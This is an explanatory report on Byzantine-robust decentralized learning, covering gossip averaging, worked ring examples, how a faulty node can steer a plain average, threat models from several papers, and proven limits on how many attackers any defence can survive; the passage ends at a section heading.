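# Worst-case attackers in decentralized learning

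## How decentralized learning works and what a Byzantine fault is

Decentralized learning trains one machine-learning model on many computers that exchange models or updates directly, without a central server. Each computer (a node) keeps its own data, trains its own copy of the model on it, and regularly averages that copy with those of a few neighbours. Hospitals could train a diagnostic model this way without pooling patient records. *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (2026) reports a small trial on tissue images, with six nodes. Sensor networks and robot swarms are other candidates, since their devices can often communicate only with others nearby.

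Decentralized learning is vulnerable because each node merges whatever its neighbours send into its own model, and no central server checks what is sent. Researchers who work on Byzantine robustness assume the worst case, in which some nodes may send anything at all, and ask what guarantees still hold for the other nodes.

### One round of training

In this report, a model is a long list of numbers called parameters. A loss function measures how badly the model does on some data, and training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. The standard training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It draws a small random sample of the data, computes the gradient of the loss on that sample (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats. Each gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient on the full data, but the estimates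 are right on average.

The decentralized version adds conversation between neighbours. In one round, every node

1. takes an SGD step on its own data,
2. sends the resulting model to its neighbours and receives theirs,
3. replaces its model with a weighted average of its own and the ones it received.

The third step is aggregation, and using a plain weighted average for it is called gossip averaging. In *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017) average first and then apply the gradient, and they note that their analysis also holds if the order is reversed. Combining local gradient steps with averaging is older than deep learning, and the survey *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) traces it back to work from 1986.

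In symbols, write $x_i^t$ for the model of node $i$ at round $t$, $g_i$ for the gradient on its data and $s$ for the size of the training step. Then

$$x_i^{t+1/2} = x_i^t - s\,g_i(x_i^t), \qquad x_i^{t+1} = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j^{t+1/2}.$$

Node $i$ gives node $j$ the weight $W_{ij}$, which is zero if the two have no link, and gives itself the weight $W_{ii}$. The weights are never negative, each node's weights sum to 1, and two honest nodes (nodes that follow the protocol) give each other equal weight.

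As an example of one round, suppose four honest nodes, A, B, C and D, form a ring, so that each has two neighbours. The model is a single number $x$. The values that best fit the nodes' data are 6, 12, 18 and 36 respectively. Writing $a_i$ for a node's value, its local loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(x-a_i)^2$, with gradient $x-a_i$. The average loss over the four nodes is smallest at $x=18$. Every node starts at $x=0$ and takes a training step of size ½, which moves it halfway to its own $a_i$. Each node then averages its new value with those of its two neighbours, giving each of the three a weight of ⅓.

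| Node | Neighbours | Value its data favour | After local training | After averaging | After averaging again, without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, D | 6 | 3 | 9 | 8.33 |
| B | A, C | 12 | 6 | 6 | 8.67 |
| C | B, D | 18 | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| D | A, C | 36 | 18 | 10 | 10 |

Node A, for example, computes (3 + 6 + 18)/3 = 9. The mean of the four values stays at 9 throughout, while the gap between the highest and the lowest shrinks from 15 to 5 to about 1.7. Repeated averaging would bring all four to 9. B has no link to D, so D's 18 doesn't affect B until the second averaging, when it reaches B through A and C.

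If the nodes keep alternating training and averaging, their mean moves half the remaining distance to 18 each round (9, then 13.5, and so on). The individual nodes stay somewhat apart because each training step moves a node towards its own data.

### The network as a graph

Draw each node as a point and each link as a line with a weight on it, and the network becomes a weighted graph. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, write the gossip step in terms of differences between neighbours:

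$$x_i^{t+1} = x_i^t - \eta \sum_j w_{ij}\,(x_i^t - x_j^t).$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the link and $\eta$ is a communication step size, which is separate from the training step $s$. If every link in the ring has weight 1 and $\eta$ is ⅓, this formula gives the same numbers as the table.

The link weights fit into one matrix, the Laplacian. Each diagonal entry is the sum of the weights on one node's links, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the weight between two nodes. The Laplacian's smallest non-zero eigenvalue, the algebraic connectivity $\mu$, controls how fast gossip brings a connected network to agreement. If $\eta$ is small enough, every step multiplies the total squared distance from the average by at most $1-\eta\mu$. A network that is easy to cut in two has a small $\mu$. For the ring of four, $\mu$ is 2.

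Now suppose that D is a Byzantine node, which may send any message at any time. The honest subgraph is what remains after deleting the Byzantine nodes and their links. Here it is a chain from A through B to C, with $\mu$ equal to 1. If B were Byzantine too, A and C would have no honest route to each other. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) rules that case out by assumption, because honest nodes in separate pieces cannot reliably exchange information and so cannot train on their combined data. The assumption restricts where the Byzantine nodes are in the network but not what they send.

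### Why honest nodes disagree

When everyone in the ring is honest, A holds 9 and D holds 10 at the start of the second round, so they nearly agree. After local training, A sends out 7.5 and D sends out 23. Neither has malfunctioned, and the values differ because A's and D's data favour different values.

Nodes normally hold different kinds of data in practice, which is called data heterogeneity. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) classifies the ways this happens. People write the same words with different slants and stroke widths. Kangaroos live in Australia and in zoos, so the mix of labels depends on where the photographs are taken. Objects with the same label can also look different from place to place, as parked cars do in winter where it snows. Some nodes also hold far more data than others.

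Theorists usually assume a limit on the effect. He et al. assume that the squared distance between an honest node's expected gradient and the average honest gradient, averaged over the honest nodes, is at most some number $\zeta^2$. In the ring, $\zeta^2$ is 126, whatever the current model. This is separate from the noise of random sampling, which the example leaves out. A node can reduce that noise by drawing larger samples, but larger samples don't reduce $\zeta^2$.

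Because of heterogeneity, an unusual message is poor evidence of misbehaviour. A receives 9 from B and 23 from D, so D's message looks suspicious. But D is honest, and if the others discarded its messages for being unusual, they would lose its data and settle around 12 instead of 18.

### How federated learning differs

Google researchers proposed federated learning for training on phones. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) describes a scheme in which a server sends the current model to a random fraction of the devices each round. Each device trains the model on its own data and returns the result, and the server averages the results, giving more weight to devices with more data. As in decentralized learning, the raw data stay on the device. Unlike in decentralized learning, a server receives every update of the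 round and sends everyone the same model. In the four-node example, with equal amounts of data, a server would compute the average, 9, and send it to all four nodes in one step, whereas the nodes in the ring hold 9, 6, 11 and 10 after the first round.

Decentralized learning gives up the advantage of a central server for practical reasons. All traffic runs through the server, everyone has to trust it, and training stops if it fails. Lian and colleagues found that on slow networks their decentralized method could run up to ten times faster than well-tuned centralized ones, because the busiest node communicates only with its neighbours instead of with every node. However, accuracy and speed then depend on the shape of the network.

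Removing the server changes two things for an attacker. First, no participant can compare all the updates any more. B never receives D's message, so it can at most judge D by its effect on A and C. Second, a dishonest node can send a different message to each of its neighbours, whereas in federated learning a dishonest participant sends messages only to the server.

(The vocabulary is unsettled. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, reserve "decentralized" for systems without a server, but they warn that other writers use "distributed" and "decentralized" interchangeably or the other way round. McMahan and colleagues call federated learning itself a decentralized approach.)

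### From generals to gradients

The idea of a Byzantine fault began with the possibility of telling different listeners different things. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease describe an army whose divisions are camped around an enemy city. The generals must agree on a plan, but they can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. Lamport recalls in a note on the paper that he chose a story because the dining philosophers, a computing problem also presented as a story, had attracted more attention than he thought it deserved. He originally made the generals Albanian, but changed this after Jack Goldberg reminded him that there were Albanians outside Albania.

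The concern behind the story was computer reliability. A broken component may send conflicting information to different parts of a system, and the three researchers thought that people often overlooked this kind of failure. They had already analysed it, without the name, in an earlier paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*; before that, the general belief was that three processors could cover for a faulty one. The generals show why they cannot. A commander orders one lieutenant to attack and the other to retreat. The lieutenants compare notes, and the first hears from the second that the order was "retreat". He has no way to tell whether the commander lied to one of them or his fellow lieutenant is lying now. (With ordinary unsigned messages, agreement turns out to require that more than two-thirds of the generals be loyal.)

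A crash is a much milder fault. As Yang and colleagues describe it, a node that crashes works as intended up to some moment and then stops interacting with the others. Gossip copes fairly well with this because information can take other routes through the network, as *On Gossip Algorithms for Machine Learning with Pairwise Objectives* (2026) notes for devices that pause or disconnect. Suppose D goes silent in the first round of the example, just before the exchange, and A and C shift D's weight onto their own values. A then holds 4, B holds 6 and C holds 8. Their mean is 6, as it was before they averaged, so only D's data is lost. A Byzantine node may also go silent, but it may just as well keep sending plausible messages.

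Two papers from 2017 introduced Byzantine faults into model training, both in systems with a server. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, were motivated by federated learning, where an outsider might reprogram somebody's phone. They assume that a limited number of machines, possibly different ones each round, send the server arbitrary vectors instead of gradients. They observe that one such machine can completely skew the server's average.

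Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved something more general: no linear combination of the workers' updates survives even one Byzantine worker. The proof takes a line. Say the server computes $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ from the vectors $V_1,\dots,V_n$, with every $\lambda_i$ non-zero, and the attacker would like the result to be $U$. Knowing the other vectors, the attacker sends

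$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n}\lambda_i V_i\Big)$$

and the sum comes out as exactly $U$.

Gossip averaging is also a linear combination, so the same attack works in the ring. Suppose an attacker controls D in the first round and wants A's next value to be 100. A holds 3 and receives 6 from B, so D sends A 3 × 100 − 3 − 6 = 291, while sending C the 18 that an honest D would have sent. After the round, A holds 100, B holds 6 and C holds 11. B has no link to D, but one more averaging step moves it to (100 + 6 + 11)/3 = 39. Gaucher and colleagues describe the same two stages, in which a Byzantine neighbour moves one node's update to any value it chooses and gossip then spreads the damage.

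The older remedies for Byzantine faults are hard to apply when machines train a model together. Blanchard and colleagues consider the classical remedy, in which all the machines agree on every step, and find two ways to apply it. The machines could all repeat the same computation on the same data, which defeats the purpose of dividing the work. Or they could agree on which update to apply, but then they cannot check that anyone computed it correctly from real data. Loyal generals succeed if they all follow the same reasonable order, but nodes training a model need an update that improves it, and even honest nodes propose different updates.

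So a plain average gives no protection against a single Byzantine neighbour. Screening out numbers like 291 would stop that attack, but the attacker could send a smaller number, or one that looks exactly like a message from an honest node with unusual data. A useful guarantee must therefore hold whatever Byzantine nodes send.

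## What the worst-case attacker may do and what still limits it

He and colleagues write $x_i^{t+1/2} = *$ for a Byzantine node in their algorithm, where the asterisk stands for any vector. The node sends this vector where an honest node would send the result of its training step. Chen and colleagues use a star for the same purpose and note that its value may differ between machines, rounds and runs of the program. Without a server, a Byzantine node may also send different vectors to different recipients. The vectors need not depend on the node's data or on anything it sent before.

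### One message controls a plain average

Suppose that a node holds the value 2. Two honest neighbours send it 4 and 6, a Byzantine neighbour sends it some number $m$, and the node gives each of the four values a weight of ¼. The three honest values have a mean of 4. The node computes

$$\frac{2+4+6+m}{4} = 3 + \frac{m}{4}.$$

An attacker that wants the result to be 0 sends −12. If it wants 100, it sends 388.

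Node $i$ gives weight $W_{ik}$ to the message from a Byzantine neighbour $k$. As in the proof by Blanchard and colleagues, the attacker computes this message by subtracting the other values' contribution from its target and dividing the result by $W_{ik}$. The message is a whole vector, so a single one sets every parameter of the node's model.

Adding honest neighbours doesn't protect the average. Suppose the node has 98 honest neighbours instead of two, all 100 values have weight 1/100, and the mean of the 99 honest values is still 4. The attacker can still bring the average to 0 by sending −396 instead of −12. To move the average by some amount, the attacker must change its message by that amount divided by $W_{ik}$. A smaller weight requires a larger change, but the attacker may send any value, so a plain average is protected only if every neighbour is honest.

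The fraction starts to matter once the node limits what a single message can do. If the node ignored the rule "anything goes" and forced every message into the range from 0 to 10, the attacker with one value in four could move the average only between 3 and 5.5. With one value in a hundred, it could move it only between 3.96 and 4.06. (Choosing such a range without silencing honest nodes that have unusual data is the hard part.)

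The attacker can also control the damage that gossip carries to more distant nodes. *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows what a Byzantine node must send to add a vector $v$ to the model of a node several links away. For each node on the path after itself, the attacker multiplies $v$ by that node's number of neighbours plus one, then adds the result to its honest message. In the ring of A, B, C and D, every node has two neighbours and D is two links from B. With averaging alone, D adds $9v$ to the message it sends A and sends C its honest message. A's average then moves by $3v$, and one round later B's moves by $v$.

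### What knowledge, collusion and timing add

The attacker has to know the values 2, 4 and 6 to work out that it should send −12. Without them it can still do a lot of damage, since a message of −1,000,000 puts the average at −249,997. Knowledge makes the attack more precise, which matters once the node has a defence. If the node discards everything outside the range from 0 to 10, a message of −12 has no effect, but an attacker that knows the rule can send 0, the lowest value the node accepts.

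He and colleagues assume that Byzantine nodes know the data, the algorithm and the models of all the honest nodes. In the setting of Chen and colleagues, which has a server, the attacker even knows the random numbers that the server draws. This defeats an otherwise tempting defence, in which the server averages a random selection of the updates. An attacker that knows the draw can fit its message to whichever updates the server picks. (Since the attacker knows everyone's data from the start, a guarantee against it is no protection of privacy.)

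Byzantine nodes that collude can split a false contribution among themselves. If the four-value example gains a second Byzantine neighbour and all five values have a weight of ⅕, the two false messages have to add up to −12. Each node can then send −6, which stands out less. Sending identical values also makes each message seem to confirm the other.

A Byzantine node can send different messages to different neighbours, driving apart the models that averaging would otherwise bring together. On a fully connected network, honest nodes can prevent this with secure broadcast protocols, which guarantee that they all hold identical copies of each message. He et al. point out that these protocols aren't available when nodes can communicate only with their neighbours.

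A Byzantine node may also change its behaviour over time. Some defences for training with a server use each participant's past behaviour to decide whom to trust. Guo and colleagues observe that an attacker gets past these defences by behaving well at first and uploading harmful parameters only in the last few rounds.

Chen and colleagues let the attacker compromise different machines in each round, so a blacklist does not help either. A machine that sent false messages in one round may follow the protocol in the next, and over a long run every machine may have sent false messages at some point.

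This power fits a system with a server better than one without. In Chen's setting, each machine receives the current model from the server at the start of a round, and the attacker cannot corrupt the data stored on the machine, so it computes correct gradients again once the attacker moves on. In decentralized learning, each node carries its own model from round to round, so a node that the attacker released would resume with whatever model the attacker left on it. He et al. and Gaucher et al. both assume a fixed set of Byzantine nodes.

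### What still limits the attacker

An attacker with all of these powers and no limits would always win, because it could control every neighbour of every honest node. The guarantees therefore depend on assumptions about where the attacker is in the network and what it can interfere with.

The most important limit is on the Byzantine weight $b$, the largest total weight that any honest node gives to its Byzantine neighbours. (In the four-value example, the node's total is ¼.) The number of Byzantine nodes would be a misleading measure because, as He and colleagues explain, a Byzantine node can send a different message along each link, so the weight of its links to honest nodes is what matters. One Byzantine node with heavy links to everyone can influence the whole network, while many with light links may have very little effect. The two measures are equivalent when every node has a link of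 equal weight to every other.

Nobody in the network can measure $b$, because nobody knows which nodes are Byzantine. Yet the algorithm of Gaucher and colleagues takes an upper bound on $b$ as an input. Chen and colleagues similarly assume that the maximum number of compromised machines is available to the server, reasoning that it can be estimated from past failures. That is reasonable for malfunctions but less reasonable for deliberate attacks, which need not follow past rates. If the true number exceeds the assumed maximum, the guarantee no longer applies.

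The honest subgraph must also be connected, so the position of the Byzantine nodes matters as well as their number. Suppose six nodes, numbered in order, form a ring with links of weight 1. If nodes 1 and 2 are Byzantine, the other four form a chain with an algebraic connectivity of about 0.59. If nodes 1 and 4 are Byzantine, the honest nodes split into two pairs with no honest route between them. In both cases, no honest node has more than one Byzantine neighbour, so $b$ is the same.

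Gaucher and colleagues define a class of networks, $\Gamma_{\mu_{\min},b}$. A network belongs to the class if the algebraic connectivity of its honest subgraph is at least $\mu_{\min}$ and its Byzantine weight is at most $b$. The same physical network can be inside or outside the class, depending on which nodes are Byzantine.

The attacker can affect an honest node only through messages. He et al. assume that Byzantine nodes can neither modify an honest node's state nor tamper with messages between two honest nodes. In the four-value example, the node can therefore be sure only of its own value, 2. For this reason, several defences compare every incoming model with the node's own. An experiment in which the attacker directly overwrites an honest node's model falls outside this threat model.

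Most analyses also assume that all nodes work in synchronous rounds, so a node that sends nothing during a round can be identified as faulty. In the scheme of Chen and colleagues, when the server receives nothing from a machine, it treats the machine as faulty and fills in an arbitrary value. Without common rounds, nobody could tell a silent attacker from an honest node on a slow connection.

The number of identities an attacker can create must also be limited. In a Sybil attack, one attacker joins under many false identities. If each new identity obtains links to honest nodes, the Byzantine weight can grow past any bound the defence assumed. He et al. set Sybil attacks aside as an important but separate problem. Digital signatures could authenticate messages, but every node would need a unique identifier known to all the others, which they consider impossible on general networks. The decentralized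 remedies they cite sometimes rely on blockchains or on proof that each identity belongs to a different person.

### When the attacker sits on the links

*RESIST* (Fang, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that messages between honest nodes arrive intact. It studies a man-in-the-middle attack, in which every node is honest but an attacker can change messages in transit to any value. In each time slot, the attacker can alter messages on at most $b$ of the links coming into each node, where $b$ counts links instead of adding up their weights. The attacker may choose different links in every slot. With $b=1$, a node might receive a false message from one neighbour in one slot and from another neighbour in the next.

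Describing this attack in the older terms, by calling a node Byzantine if the attacker ever altered one of its messages, could make every node Byzantine over a long run. Fang and colleagues similarly argue that treating every link the attacker has ever used as permanently compromised can be too conservative, because it treats attacks at different times as simultaneous. They don't claim that moving attacks do more damage than the worst fixed one.

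Representing a Byzantine node as an attack on links works better than the reverse. In this model, the attacker permanently controls all of the node's outgoing links, and the node's loss function is a constant, so its data play no part. The honest nodes then receive exactly what a Byzantine node could have sent them, and the convergence results apply to them. Fang and colleagues stress that this is a device for the analysis, since attacks on nodes and attacks on links differ in a real network.

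Defending against the wider threat requires a better connected network. In the RESIST algorithm, each node discards the $b$ largest and $b$ smallest values its neighbours send for each parameter, so up to $2b$ incoming links may contribute nothing. The guarantee requires that at least two nodes can still reach all the others, no matter which $2b$ incoming links are deleted at each node.

The ring of four fails this test even for $b=1$, because each node has only two incoming links and would end up alone. Five fully connected nodes pass because each keeps two incoming links. Any group that receives nothing from outside must therefore have at least three members, and five nodes are too few for two separate groups of that size.

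The aim of training also depends on whether the attacker controls nodes or only links. A Byzantine node can lie about its data, so training can at most guarantee a model that fits the honest nodes' data. When all the nodes are honest and only the links are under attack, training can aim to fit every node's data.

| | He and colleagues | Gaucher and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
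| What the attacker controls | A fixed set of nodes | A fixed set of nodes | Links, possibly different ones in each time slot |
| What it may send | Anything, and something different to each neighbour | Anything, and something different to each neighbour | Any replacement for a message on an attacked link |
| What it knows | The honest nodes' data and models, and the algorithm | Everything | No limit stated |
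| Messages between honest nodes | Arrive intact | Arrive intact | May arrive altered |
| Limit on its influence | Total weight of Byzantine neighbours at each honest node | Total weight of Byzantine neighbours at each honest node | Number of attacked incoming links at each node in each slot |
| Connectivity required | Connected honest subgraph | Honest subgraph with algebraic connectivity of at least $\mu_{\min}$ | At least two nodes that reach all others after any deletion of $2b$ incoming links per node |
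| Timing | Synchronous | Synchronous | Synchronous |
| Whose data the model should fit | Honest nodes' | Honest nodes' | All nodes' |

### The guarantee, with its quantifiers

Gaucher and colleagues first state what a defence should achieve when the nodes exchange models. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of honest nodes, $x_i$ the model of node $i$ before the exchange and $x_i^+$ its model afterwards. Let $\bar{x}$ be the mean of the honest models before the exchange. An algorithm is $r$-robust on a network, for some $r<1$, if

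$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}} \|x_i^+-\bar{x}\|^2 \;\le\; r\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}} \|x_i-\bar{x}\|^2$$

whatever models the honest nodes start from. In other words, communication must bring the honest nodes closer, on average, to their original mean, even though Byzantine nodes took part in it.

Their own algorithm, they prove, achieves this with $r = 1-\eta(\mu_{\min}-2\rho b)$. Here $\eta$ is the communication step size, which must be small enough, and $\rho$ is a constant that describes the aggregation rule. The result holds if $2\rho b$ is smaller than $\mu_{\min}$. With all the quantifiers in place, the claim is that

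- for every network and every placement of Byzantine nodes in $\Gamma_{\mu_{\min},b}$,
- for every set of models that the honest nodes may hold,
- and for every choice of messages by the Byzantine nodes,

the error after the exchange is at most $r$ times the error before it.

The nodes fix their algorithm before any of these choices, so the messages may depend on the algorithm and on everything else. Omniscience and collusion therefore need no separate treatment in the proof, because "every choice of messages" already includes the one that a perfectly informed and coordinated attacker would make.

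The four-value example shows how to check infinitely many possible messages at once. Suppose the node takes the median of 2, 4, 6 and $m$ instead of their average. (The median of four numbers is the mean of the middle two.) If $m$ is 2 or less, the middle two are 2 and 4, so the median is 3. If $m$ is 6 or more, they are 4 and 6, so the median is 5. For any $m$ in between, the median is between 3 and 5. So whatever the Byzantine neighbour sends, the node ends up within 1 of the honest mean, 4. The plain average, $3+m/4$, has no such bound.

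This argument does not depend on where $m$ came from. The median is 3 whether a saboteur sent −12 or a faulty machine flipped the sign of a 12, so the guarantee requires no model of motive or method. Chen and colleagues accordingly use Byzantine failures to represent the unpredictability of very large systems as well as malice. Data poisoning falls under the same bound, because a node that follows the protocol on corrupted data sends a message that the proof already allows.

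A defence against worst-case attackers can still rely on assumptions about how they behave. In the defence of Guo and colleagues, each node shortlists the neighbours whose models are closest to its own, then keeps those whose models perform well on its own data. They present it as a defence against any number of Byzantine nodes. Fang and colleagues object that its analysis assumes faulty nodes send outliers, and they classify it as a defence against something weaker than a Byzantine attack. An attacker that knows of the assumption can send values that aren't outliers.

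A guarantee for one exchange doesn't automatically cover a whole sequence of them. The inequality measures the distance to the honest mean before the exchange, and Byzantine messages can shift that mean a little each time. Gaucher and colleagues therefore prove a separate bound for repeated exchanges without training in between. The honest nodes converge to a common model, and the squared distance between their mean and the original mean never exceeds

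$$\frac{4\delta}{\gamma(1-\delta)^2}, \qquad \delta=\frac{2\rho b}{\mu_{\min}},$$

times the initial variance of the honest models. The number $\gamma$ measures how well connected the honest subgraph is, with 1 for a fully connected network with equal weights and values near 0 for one that is easy to cut in two. When $\gamma$ is small the factor can be greater than 1. The honest nodes may then agree closely with each other on a model that is further from the original mean than their own models were on average.

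For training itself, He and colleagues bound the squared gradient of the honest nodes' average loss, taken at the mean honest model and averaged over the rounds. If the Byzantine weight is small enough compared with $\gamma^2$ (they define $\gamma$ slightly differently), this quantity falls to roughly the order of $b\zeta^2/\gamma^2$ after enough rounds, whatever messages the Byzantine nodes send. A small gradient means that training has nearly reached a point where it would stop on its own. If the honest nodes' data are alike, $\zeta^2$ is zero and the bound goes to zero, but with heterogeneous data some error may remain however long training lasts.

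The theorem from He and colleagues assumes that each node sets a threshold correctly, but Gaucher and colleagues point out that this requires knowing which neighbours are honest. In their experiments, He and colleagues instead set the threshold with a practical rule that the theorem doesn't cover.

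## How many attackers any defence can survive

The guarantees described so far hold only while the Byzantine weight is small enough. A better algorithm might relax that condition, but no algorithm can remove it. Researchers prove this by describing two situations that look identical to an honest node but require different answers, so whatever the node does is wrong in one of them. Such proofs set an upper limit on the breakdown point of any defence, which is the amount of Byzantine influence beyond which the defence gives no guarantee.

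### Three generals and the one-third limit

In the story of the three generals, the loyal lieutenant can't tell whether the commander or the other lieutenant is the traitor, so one traitor among three is too many for any defence to survive.

Nine generals also can't be guaranteed to agree if three of them are traitors. Suppose some method let nine generals agree despite any three traitors. Then three generals could use it too, with each playing the parts of three of the nine. A single traitor among them would control only three parts, which the method tolerates, so the three generals would agree. But three generals can't be guaranteed to agree when one is a traitor, so no such method exists. The same argument works for any number of traitors, and Pease and colleagues state that tolerating $n$ faulty processors requires $3n+1$ processors in total.

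This result depends on traitors being able to lie about what somebody else said. With digital signatures, $2n+1$ processors are enough, so three generals can cope with one traitor. The second lieutenant can no longer invent an order to retreat, because he can't forge the commander's signature. If the first lieutenant sees two conflicting orders signed by the commander, he knows the commander is the traitor.

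A server also raises the limit. Yang and colleagues survey systems in which every node sends a server its vote on which of two hypotheses is true. The server is reduced to guessing only when half of the nodes are Byzantine. Each node sends one message, and only to the server, so a Byzantine node cannot send conflicting messages to different recipients.

Without a server, the shape of the network also matters. Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986) show in *Easy Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Consensus Problems* that a network without signatures needs more than $3f$ nodes to tolerate $f$ faults, and must stay connected after any $2f$ of them are deleted. The ring of four from earlier has enough nodes for $f=1$ but fails the second condition, since deleting B and D separates A from C. If B tells A that C holds 0 and D tells A that C holds 1, A can't know which of them is lying.

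### One attacker between two groups

He et al. show how much damage a single node can do in a badly connected network. Their example has two groups of 50 honest nodes. Each group is a clique, meaning that every node in it is linked to all the others. One link joins the two cliques, much as a single radio link might join two clusters of sensors. A Byzantine node has one link into each clique.

Each of the 100 honest nodes holds either 0 or 1, and the goal is for them to compute the average of their values. Every node in the left clique holds 0. We compare two cases.

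- In world 1, everyone in the right clique also holds 0, so the true average is 0. The Byzantine node invents a third clique of 50 nodes that all hold 1. Towards the left clique, it behaves exactly as a member of that clique would.
- In world 2, everyone in the right clique holds 1, so the true average is 0.5. This time the Byzantine node invents a clique whose members all hold 0.

In both worlds, the left clique has one link that seems to lead to a clique of zeros and another that seems to lead to a clique of ones. An algorithm could favour one link, but the attacker may be at the end of either. Since the left clique can't tell the two worlds apart, it has to give the same answer in both. The best compromise is 0.25, which is off by 0.25 in each world. Any other answer is further off in one of them.

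The attacker here is one of 101 nodes and controls two of the 2,453 links. As the cliques grow, its share of the links falls roughly as the inverse square of the clique size, but the unavoidable error stays the same.

With a map of the network, the left clique could detect the invented clique, but it would still learn about the right clique from only two nodes, the Byzantine one and the one at the far end of the joining link. If these two contradict each other, the left clique can't tell which is lying, which is the same problem A had in the ring of four.

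If all 101 nodes were linked to each other, a single attacker would be far below the one-third limit, so the damage comes from the attacker's position in the network. He and colleagues also looked for this effect in simulations that varied the Byzantine weight $b$ and the connectivity measure $\gamma$ of the honest subgraph. The error remaining under their own defence rose almost linearly with $b/\gamma^2$, and neither quantity alone explained it.

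### A limit in terms of connectivity and weight

Two cliques joined by one link are an extreme case. Gaucher and colleagues derive a limit for networks in general from $r$-robustness, which requires that exchanging models bring the honest nodes closer, on average, to their original mean. The exchange reduces disagreement among the honest nodes, but false messages can shift their mean. When $r<1$, the reduction outweighs the shift.

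Guaranteeing some $r<1$ is a weak requirement, because nodes that ignore every message keep their models, which gives $r=1$. An algorithm that doesn't meet it can't guarantee that communicating is better than not communicating.

The class $\Gamma_{\mu_{\min},b}$ contains the networks whose honest subgraph has algebraic connectivity at least $\mu_{\min}$ and whose Byzantine weight is at most $b$. The theorem is that if $2b\ge\mu_{\min}$, then for every algorithm there is a network in the class on which the algorithm isn't $r$-robust for any $r<1$.

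The proof uses three cliques of $m$ nodes each. Every node is also linked to $k$ nodes in each of the other two cliques, and all links have weight 1. One whole clique is Byzantine, but the honest nodes don't know which. Each honest node has $k$ Byzantine neighbours, so $b=k$. The algebraic connectivity $\mu$ of the honest subgraph is $2k$, so $2b=\mu$.

Suppose first that the nodes in clique 1 hold 0, and that clique 2 claims to hold 0 while clique 3 claims to hold 12. If clique 3 is Byzantine, all the honest nodes already hold 0 and their error is zero. An $r$-robust algorithm must keep it at zero, so clique 1 has to stay at 0. Clique 1 must also stay at 0 if clique 2 is Byzantine, because it receives the same messages in both cases. In general, a clique that receives its own value from one of the other cliques must keep that value.

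Now let cliques 1 and 2 be honest, holding 0 and 12, and let clique 3 be Byzantine. Clique 3 reports a value of 0 to clique 1 and 12 to clique 2. Each honest clique receives its own value from one neighbouring clique, so neither changes its value. The true mean is 6, and every honest node is still 6 away from it after the exchange.

With $m=k=1$ the network is a triangle, and the argument is the story of the three generals again. With $m=100$ and $k=2$, each honest node has 101 honest neighbours and only two Byzantine ones, yet the algorithm fails in just the same way. More honest neighbours don't raise the limit if they all belong to the same tight group. (The Byzantine nodes are still a third of the whole network in this construction. The two-clique example shows that they needn't be.)

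In a fully connected network with links of weight 1, $\mu$ equals the number of honest nodes and $b$ the number of Byzantine ones. The condition $2b<\mu$ then requires more than twice as many honest nodes as Byzantine ones, which is the one-third limit.

With 20 fully connected honest nodes, $\mu$ is 20 and up to nine attackers fall below the limit. Nine attackers would be 31% of all 29 nodes, and ten would be exactly a third of 30. If the same 20 honest nodes form a ring, $\mu$ drops to $2-2\cos(2\pi/20)$, or about 0.098. A single Byzantine neighbour gives $2b=2$, which is about 20 times $\mu$. Reducing all the link weights by the same factor wouldn't help, because $\mu$ and $b$ would shrink in the same proportion.

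| How the 20 honest nodes are linked (all weights 1) | Honest neighbours per node | $\mu$ | Most Byzantine neighbours per honest node with $2b<\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone to everyone | 19 | 20 | 9 |
| Two cliques of ten, each node linked to five in the other clique in a regular pattern | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Two cliques of ten, each node linked to one in the other clique | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Two cliques of ten, joined by a single link | 9 or 10 | 0.17 | 0 |
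| Ring | 2 | 0.098 | 0 |

The third row is rather striking. Its nodes each have ten honest neighbours, and the condition still excludes a single Byzantine one.

However, the theorem shows only that when $2b\ge\mu$, every algorithm fails on at least one network in the class. It doesn't show that every such network is indefensible. On any particular network whose honest subgraph is connected, an algorithm that happened to ignore exactly the attackers would succeed, but it would fail on some other network, or on the same one with the attackers elsewhere. Gaucher and colleagues say this explicitly and add that limits based on other properties of a network might allow more attackers on specific shapes. A ring of 20 with one Byzantine neighbour may therefore be defensible, but the proof would have to use some property of the ring besides $\mu$ and $b$.

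In 2025, the only rules they could prove to work right up to the limit required knowing which neighbours are honest. The best practical rule they offered was guaranteed to work only up to half that limit, and they left open whether a practical rule could reach the full limit.

Without a common clock, messages can arrive late, so a Byzantine node could stall its neighbours indefinitely by sending nothing. Honest nodes therefore have to update before every message has arrived. Gaucher and colleagues let each node update once the missing messages have a total weight of at most $b$. In their analysis, this halves the Byzantine weight that the guarantee can tolerate.

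All of these numbers depend on what the honest nodes are trying to achieve. Approximate consensus, an older goal that is stricter than $r$-robustness, requires the honest nodes to converge to a common model that is a weighted average of their starting models, with no negative weights. For models with $d$ parameters and $f$ Byzantine nodes, repeated exchanges can't achieve this with fewer than $(d+2)f+1$ nodes, according to a 2014 result that Gaucher and colleagues cite. A model with a million parameters would need 1,000,003 nodes to withstand one attacker. For training, it is enough that the models get closer to the mean, and the limit for that doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

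### The error that unusual data make unavoidable

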